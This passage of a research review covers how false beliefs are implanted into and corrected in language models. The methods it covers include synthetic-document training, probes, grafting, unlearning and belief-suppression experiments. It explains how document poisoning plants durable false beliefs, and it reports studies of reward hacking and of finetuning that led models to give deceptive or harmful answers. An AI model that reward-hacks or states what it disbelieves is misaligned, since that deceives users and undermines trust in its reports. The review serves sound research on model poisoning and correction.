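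Even when a probe detects implanted falsehoods, the result is hard to interpret. Suppose two numbers describe a model's activity, with ordinary truths at (1, 0), ordinary falsehoods at (−1, 0) and implanted falsehoods at (1, 1). A standard probe with weights (2, 0) gives truths and implanted falsehoods the same score of 2, or an 88 per cent probability of being true. The harder test can use weights of (2, −3). Truths still score 2, but implanted falsehoods now score −1, or 27 per cent. The second activity number might reflect the model's doubt about the claim, or it might reflect the documents' style.

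The implanted truths partly guard against this, because a probe that reacted to all synthetic documents would misclassify those truths. But the documents contained many more words of surprise than ordinary web pages, and one feature the probe relied on responds to how normal something is. Slocum and colleagues accept that a probe may be picking up such quirks. Another feature responds to hypothetical scenarios, which would be consistent with the model treating the claim as a supposition.

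The claims that the probes failed to detect are the best evidence that document training can produce something close to ordinary knowledge. But these probes use only a weighted sum, so a more complex probe might still find a difference.

### Correcting an account and entrenching one

The same process could replace a false account with a true one. If plausibility works the same way in this direction, a true account should often be easier to implant, because much of the model's other knowledge agrees with it. But the correction would cover only what its author thought to include. In the baking example, if the description never mentions misprints, the model might keep believing the misprint story and use it to explain away the new temperature.

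A few thousand consistent documents were enough to implant many false claims, and the resulting beliefs survived warnings, debate and reasoning. In several model families ranging from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, belief in the implanted claims stayed level or rose with size. False claims on the web may produce weaker beliefs, because other documents usually contradict them.

Slocum and colleagues state that they studied isolated factual beliefs, not larger interconnected systems. Their descriptions include supporting details, which the trained models cite, but the tests measure belief in the account, not which parts support the others. Nobody removed the central claim of one of these accounts to see whether the remaining details would restore it.

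### Damage to unrelated beliefs

Researchers usually apply document training to a model already trained as a chat assistant. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found that this can blur the model's distinction between real and invented things, a side effect they call reality drift. After they trained Qwen3-14B on documents meant to instil hidden habits, such as self-promotion, the probability it assigned to Harry Potter being real rose from 1 to 55 per cent. For the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, the probability rose from 3 to 53 per cent.

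These documents lacked the tag Slocum and colleagues use. Adding it reduced the average probability that fictional things were real from 51.7 to 25.7 per cent, and for names the researchers had made up, from 58.8 to 27.7 per cent. It also weakened the habits the training was meant to instil.

Nutter and colleagues propose another remedy, called grafting. They train a copy of the model from before its chat training, record the change in its weights, Δ, and add that change to the finished assistant:

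grafted weights = chat model's weights + Δ

With grafting, the documents never directly alter what the model learned in chat training. In a test with five false claims, grafting produced a belief score of 82, compared with 93 for the usual method, but avoided 73 per cent of the reality drift on made-up names and 94 per cent of the loss in general ability. This would suit someone correcting a belief system, who wants to change what the model believes about one subject and keep everything else. Grafting requires the earlier version of the model, which companies do not always release.

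### From single claims to wider outlooks

Some researchers have begun to train models on more than individual facts. *Social Priors* (2026) implants descriptions of whole "worlds" of AI users. It groups the targets of earlier work into facts about the world, about the model's own situation, and about how AI systems behave. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on liberal or conservative conversations. These models' answers to broader questions about worldview also shifted, but less so the further the questions were from the training material.

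Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, studied a more structured set of beliefs. They used the psychiatrist Aaron Beck's cognitive model, the basis of cognitive behavioural therapy. In this theory, a core belief about oneself, such as "I am incapable", shapes a person's rules for living, passing thoughts, ways of coping, memories and explanations of events. The theory predicts that a language model that learned only the passing thoughts would also acquire the rest.

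The researchers trained ten models, ranging from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on a few hundred short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Each set of reactions reflected one of six beliefs: being worthless, unlovable or incapable, or the opposite of one of these. At most 1.2 per cent of the reactions contained a word that named the belief. The researchers then gave the models a questionnaire in which every situation had six possible replies, one for each belief, and counted the reply to which the model assigned the highest probability.

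After training, the models chose the trained belief 31 to 41 per cent of the time on the five kinds of question that training had not covered, up from 16.7 per cent. The increase was largest for direct statements of the core belief and for rules of living, at 19 to 32 percentage points, and smaller for coping, memory and explanations. Training on emotionally neutral reactions to the same events did not have this effect. The models chose the trained belief 46 to 52 per cent of the time even among replies with the same positive or negative tone, compared with 33 per cent for an even split, so the change was not only a general turn towards gloom or cheerfulness. The exception was the belief in being unlovable, where training raised choices of "worthless" more than choices of "unlovable".

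The training also changed behaviour in unrelated tasks. When asked factual questions they could answer, models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable said "I don't know" roughly three to six times as often as models trained on the reactions of someone who felt capable. This is better evidence of belief than the questionnaire, where a model only has to assign one sentence a higher probability than another.

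The result suggests that text expressing a belief's consequences can implant the belief. If someone had corrected a model's false belief that cakes need to bake at 450°F, later training on kitchen plans and oven code that assume this temperature might undo the correction, even if none of them states that cakes need it. Training on text that assumes the correct temperature could also help a correction. But beliefs about oneself may spread differently from beliefs about ovens, and most questionnaire replies still went to the other five beliefs. The effect also became less specific when the training text included reactions from a second belief, as text from many authors would.

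Another experiment suggests that a model may pass the tests of belief depth without fully absorbing the belief. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in a task's scoring instead of doing the task. Models that learn to do this often start to misbehave in unrelated situations. A prompt that describes the hacking as acceptable during training can prevent this wider misbehaviour, so Jose and Stastny tried to instil the same idea beforehand, using about 56,000 synthetic documents.

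The documents changed the model's beliefs, according to tests adapted from Slocum and colleagues. Llama 3.3 70B approved of reward hacking, applied the idea in related contexts and defended it under challenge. This belief was supposed to prevent misbehaviour after the model was trained to hack, but it seems to have made the misbehaviour worse. Misbehaviour scores after that training ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four runs with the documents, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs without them.

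In a second experiment, documents linked reward hacking to ethical views that the model had not associated with it. Models that learned to hack then expressed those views, as intended. Jose and Stastny conclude that document training can add new associations predictably but struggles to override existing ones. Their experiment concerned the effects of later training, so it does not show that factual corrections fail in the same way. The result still matters for false belief systems because correcting one means overriding existing associations, whereas many of the plausible claims that took hold most firmly had little or nothing to override.

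## Experiments that correct false beliefs already in a model

A few researchers have tried to override false answers a model already gives. They usually train the falsehoods into the model first, so they know what it learned and can compare the model with a copy that never learned them.

### How repeated falsehoods take hold

Developers often continue pretraining a finished model on newer text, some of which may be wrong. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) simulated this with Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They paired 52 facts with plausible false alternatives, such as Marseille as the capital of France, and wrote each version in many styles, from forum posts to academic prose. When a tenth of the training texts were false, the models gave the false answer 5 to 9 per cent of the time. This rose to between 27 and 33 per cent when half the texts were false,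 and to over 55 per cent when at least nine tenths were. The share of unclear answers hardly changed, so the models mostly switched from the true answer to the false one instead of becoming unsure.

Churina and colleagues also asked the models to justify their false answers. Early in training, the models gave coherent but false reasons. One model that gave helium's atomic number as 4 explained that helium has 4 protons. The model may have made up this reason on request, but it shows how a single error can gain a supporting claim that model editing would then have to address. After about 1,000 training steps, the models still gave false answers, but their reasons had broken down into fragments and repetition.

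Copying one internal state from the original model into the altered one restored the preference for the true answer in up to 56.8 per cent of cases. It worked less well where the false preference was stronger. The method does not repair the altered model, because it requires the original model and affects only the current prompt. It also does not prove that the altered model still stores the old fact, because the copied state can itself contain the true answer.

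### Waiting for a falsehood to fade

The simplest remedy would be to stop training on the falsehoods and let later training gradually remove them. Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B in *Misinformation Without Triggers*. They trained the model on 1,000 false statements about each of 11 countries, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", alongside 465 true ones. They then continued training for 2,048 steps on geography text that left out those countries.

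The falsehoods persisted. Over three runs, the number of answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. In a separate test, after training on new, unrelated text, a Llama model still gave 11 of 12 false capitals and a Gemma model gave all 12.

Tian and Rizoiu do not explain the rise, but the persistence of the false answers is unsurprising. A model can predict text about other countries equally well whether it gives Paris or Berlin as France's capital, so training on that text does little to change the false answer. The experiments on relapse showed that training on unrelated text can restore facts suppressed by unlearning, but here it did not restore the true capitals.

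### Unlearning the false documents

If the documents that taught the falsehoods are still available, another option is to make the model unlearn them. Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) tested in *RESTOR* whether this would restore the model's earlier beliefs. They trained Llama-3 8B on 3,000 generated passages containing false claims about 50 famous people, mixed with true facts about other subjects. In one version, the model's accuracy on 1,051 facts about these people fell from 65.8 to 45.7 per cent. They then used three methods to unlearn the passages, without showing the model the correct facts.

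The table shows the accuracy after unlearning and what happened to the answers that the false passages had changed from right to wrong.

| Method | Accuracy | True answer recovered | New wrong answer | False answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | 63.4% | 73.4% | 20.2% | 6.4% |
| KL divergence | 42.0% | 39.2% | 49.7% | 11.1% |
| Gradient ascent | 35.3% | 21.3% | 66.3% | 12.4% |

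All three methods removed most of the false answers, but only NPO reliably brought back the true ones. The formulas suggest a reason. Let r be the current probability of a piece of false text divided by its probability before unlearning. NPO minimises

(2/β) × log(1 + r^β)

and differentiating this with respect to the log probability gives the strength of its push against the text:

2r^β / (1 + r^β)

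With β = 1, the push starts at 1, falls to 0.18 when the text is a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth as likely. The push stays at 1 in gradient ascent, so training keeps changing the weights long after the false answer has gone and can damage the true answer.

NPO's success means that the model still held the true beliefs after it learned the false ones. Old answers persist after an edit, which makes edits of true facts easy to reverse but helps an editor when the old answer is the true one. This helps most where the model was confident in the old answer to begin with. Rezaei and colleagues could usually restore the model's true beliefs about a person's citizenship or language, but usually not those about their cause of death or awards.

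The conditions were favourable, though. The false training and the unlearning both used LoRA on the same part of the model, which probably made the change easier to reverse, and the false claims were explicit. In a harder test, the researchers put the names of five of the people into Wikipedia passages about others, so that Nelson Mandela, for instance, might replace everyone called John. Accuracy on the five fell from 67.3 to 30.9 per cent, and no method raised it above 32.4 per cent. A false belief system that a model absorbed from the web may be closer to this harder test, because much of the supporting text would assume the false beliefs without stating them.

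### A game that turns answers into decisions

Tian and Rizoiu's other remedy was to train the model on true statements about the same countries. To test whether this repaired more than the answers themselves, they invented Guess the Capital, a game that depends on the belief. A board shows eight cities, including the true capital and the false one. The model answers seven true-or-false questions, each on whether the country's capital is among four named cities, and a simple program then picks a city by a fixed rule. The training text never mentioned the game.

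Each city has its own pattern of correct answers, and any two patterns differ in exactly four places. For France, Paris and Berlin might have these patterns:

| If the capital is | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | true | true | true | true | false | false | false |
| Berlin | true | true | false | false | true | true | false |

The program picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers. If the model believes the capital is Paris but makes a mistake on question 3, its answers differ from the Paris pattern in one place and from the Berlin pattern in three, so the program still picks Paris. Berlin beats Paris only if the model's answers match the Berlin pattern on at least three of questions 3 to 6, or on two if the model's degrees of confidence break the tie in Berlin's favor. The program can also pick a third city if the answers are mixed.

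In the game, the false beliefs looked shallow even before any correction. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country. The models then preferred the false city in 95.8 to 100 per cent of sentence completions about the capitals. But in the game, the program picked the false city only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than it did with models trained on true statements. Qwen3.5-9B preferred the false capital in 99.6 per cent of completions, yet its answers led to the true capital in 96.1 per cent of games, so by the behavioural definition it did not believe the false claim it had learned to repeat.

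The false answer influenced models more when they wrote it down. Tian and Rizoiu asked models trained on the falsehoods to give the currency or continent of a country's capital. Three versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B gave the answer that fitted the false capital for 1 of 231 questions when they gave only the final answer, and for 63 when they had to name the capital first. One model, for example, gave the Chilean peso as the currency of Chile's capital, but when it had to name the capital first, it wrote "Berlin" and then "Euro". Asking only for the final answer would have missed most of these errors.

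### Correct answers and broken decisions

The researchers corrected two kinds of model. In one, false statements had been added to the true ones. In the other, false statements had replaced all the true ones, and the capitals of the 11 countries had been swapped so that each false answer was another country's true capital. Each kind had three runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B, with 2,048 steps of training on true statements.

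| How the model learned the falsehoods | True capital preferred after correction | Game accuracy before correction | Game accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added to true statements | 98.8% | 88.8% | 82.7% |
| In place of true statements | 96.4–100% | 81.1–93.5% | 6.5–17.1% |

In the second row, the correction restored nearly all the answers, but average accuracy on the game decisions fell to 10.8 per cent, below the 12.5 per cent expected from random choice. Models that had never learned the falsehoods scored 88.4 per cent after the same correction, so the true statements alone did not cause the loss. The extra training did not cause it either. Compared with an equal amount of training on unrelated text, correction lowered accuracy by 27 to 72 points more in the models trained on falsehoods than in the others.

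The correction seems to have damaged the model's ability to answer the game's questions at all, so these failures look more like collateral damage than a surviving false belief. The false capital won only 25 of the 825 games across the three runs. In 696 games, the model preferred the true capital in all five sentence completions and still led the program to a wrong city. It answered "true" about half the time, whether or not that was correct. When the list contained both capitals or neither, the right answer was the same for either belief, but the model's accuracy was 39.1 per cent, compared with 86.1 per cent for the corrected models without false training.

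It is unclear how general the damage is. It occurred in one small model, and it did not recur consistently when the true statements were left in the training text. The researchers also tested Llama and other kinds of fact, but in those tests the correction or the unrelated training also harmed models that had not been trained on falsehoods. They therefore could not attribute the damage to the falsehoods.

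In the milder case, where the false statements had been added to true ones, the corrected models preferred the true capital by a much smaller margin than models that had never learned the falsehoods. When a prompt told them to use the false capital, they did so in 125 of 165 games, compared with 72 for the other models. Corrected answers can still last in ordinary use. A Llama and a Gemma model each produced no false capitals in 48 tests, even after half a million further tokens of unrelated text.

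### Training a model to state what it disbelieves

A correction that changes only what a model says may also make the model more misaligned. Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, finetuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The more strongly the model disbelieved the answers, the more often it later gave misaligned responses, such as harmful or deceptive ones, to unrelated questions. After finetuning on mathematics, the rate rose from 4 per cent with mildly wrong answers to over 60 per cent with the most absurd.

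The researchers then implanted false versions of 12 recent events in two ways. For one set of training examples, they instructed a model to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false. For the other, they described a world in which the outcome had happened, along with its consequences. They removed these instructions before training. A probe then measured how strongly the trained model still represented the true outcome as true. With the first set, the strength of this surviving belief correlated at 0.96 with the rate of misaligned answers. The second set, which gave a coherent account, produced less misalignment than the first for 11 of the 12 events.

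Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a true update that contradicts a model's beliefs resembles a false one to the model. If so, training a model to answer 350°F while it still believes the misprint story might carry the same risk, and a corrective account that also covers the bakeries and the cookbooks would be safer. But all their experiments implanted falsehoods, and a model may retain less disbelief after a true correction. The two sets of examples also differed in wording, so coherence may not fully explain the difference in results.

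### A story that survives without its number

The false capitals are separate errors, because believing that Berlin is the capital of France gives no reason to be wrong about the capital of Chile. Tian and Rizoiu's second study concerns something closer to a belief system. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. Police said that 183 people had faced some kind of legal action over the fires, and that 24 had been charged with lighting fires deliberately. The posts therefore gave an inflated number and made a false legal claim, both of which supported a wider story that arsonists were to blame for the fires.

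The researchers trained a small Qwen model on these posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text, with three runs of each. The 100 passages made up less than 2 per cent of the training text. They gave each model 12 requests for summaries, opinions and briefings, ten of which did not mention arson. Claims of arson arrests appeared in 15 of 36 answers from models trained on the false posts, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text and 3 of 36 after training on the corrected posts.

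Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183. Others still described the arrests but gave a different number, such as 13 or 133. Searching the answers for "183" would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

To find out which part of the posts taught the story, Tian and Rizoiu varied the number and the legal wording separately:

| Training passages | Answers asserting arson arrests | Answers giving 183 |
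|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 24 people arrested for arson | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| 183 people charged | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 183 people arrested for arson | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The wording taught the story even when the number was right, so correcting the number would have left the story in place.

The model's replies also remained mostly wrong after it had largely stopped repeating the false number. Between an early and a late point in training on the original posts, replies giving 183 as the number of people charged fell from 22 of 48 to 3 of 48, but most of the earlier replies of 183 had become 133. The researchers compared each reply with thresholds of 50 and 100, as someone might when deciding whether a problem is serious enough to act on. Wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 of 96, because 133 is above both thresholds and the true figure of 24 is below them.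 Some of these wrong decisions have nothing to do with the posts, since neutral training also ended with 68.

This resembles a false belief system because the account has several parts and remains false and persuasive without one of them. The beliefs that arsonists were to blame and that there were many arrests each make the other easier to believe. However, the experiment doesn't show that the model used either belief as a reason for the other, and the table suggests that it learned them separately.

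The samples are also small. Each set of 36 answers came from only three trained models, and the number of false accounts per model ranged from 2 to 8 out of 12. The "corrected" models were trained on corrected posts from the start, so their results don't show whether accurate text can repair a model that already holds the false account. Even from accurate text, these models learned the details badly, and 18 of their 36 answers gave a wrong number of people charged. The closest thing to a repair was explaining the police's categories in the prompt, which removed the arrest claim from all 12 answers tested but would have to be repeated in every conversation.

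### Suppressing the beliefs behind a wrong answer

Niwa and colleagues worked on errors that the models had made without any deliberate false training. To find the belief behind each wrong answer, they had the model fill the gap in a sentence of the form "The concise fact to solve the problem is that ... Therefore, the answer is ...", with its own wrong answer at the end. Their search looks for a belief b that is both likely given the question x and likely to lead to the answer y:

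score = P(b | x) × P(y | x, b)

Suppose a model wrongly answers that cakes bake at 450°F. In this invented example, "professional bakeries bake at 450°F" has a probability of 0.02 after the question and gives the answer a probability of 0.9, so it scores 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.018. "Ovens have thermostats" has a higher probability, 0.05, but gives the answer a probability of only 0.1, so it scores 0.005. The search would choose the belief about bakeries.

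To find a true belief, the researchers repeated the search with the correct answer at the end of the sentence. They then suppressed each false belief together with the wrong answer, and strengthened the true belief together with the correct answer. In one example, OLMo had chosen the gyrfalcon, an Arctic bird, as the animal with the best camouflage in the Sahara. The search produced the belief that gyrfalcons are common in the Middle East and blend into the desert sand.

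The experiments tested three models of about 7 billion parameters on general knowledge questions from HotpotQA and science questions from SciQ and OpenBookQA. The table shows OLMo's accuracy on questions it had not trained on.

| Questions | Original model | Wrong answers suppressed | False beliefs suppressed too |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 42.9% | 39.6% | 46.2% |
| SciQ | 68.9% | 62.0% | 71.4% |
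| OpenBookQA | 71.7% | 65.8% | 75.4% |

In all three models, the method improved on the original model by 2.0 to 4.2 points on new questions. Suppressing only the wrong answers, and not the beliefs behind them, lowered accuracy every time. These results are the best evidence that correcting a model's reasons can help more than correcting its answers, although the gains are modest. On the training questions, the method corrected 87 to 94 per cent of the earlier mistakes, but it also turned 3.9 to 10.6 per cent of the right answers into wrong ones.

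It is less certain that the models really held the beliefs the search found. The search looks for text that would make the answer likely, but that text may not be what produced the answer, and nobody checked whether the beliefs were plausible. Niwa and colleagues infer that the models formed these beliefs by combining information, because only 20 to 32 per cent of the beliefs' wording overlapped with the pretraining text. However, an explanation made up on the spot would also have a low overlap.

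The method also suppresses only the highest-scoring belief for each wrong answer. In the baking example, that might be the claim about professional bakeries, and the misprint story would remain and could still lead the model to answer 450°F. The researchers did not test whether the model could infer the suppressed beliefs again from its other beliefs.

None of these experiments removed a system of false beliefs after researchers had mapped the beliefs and what supported them. Niwa and colleagues found individual reasons but not the links between them, and the false claims about capitals and famous people mostly did not support one another. The accounts that Slocum and colleagues implanted would suit such a test better, because the researchers wrote the supporting details and so know most of what they would have to remove.
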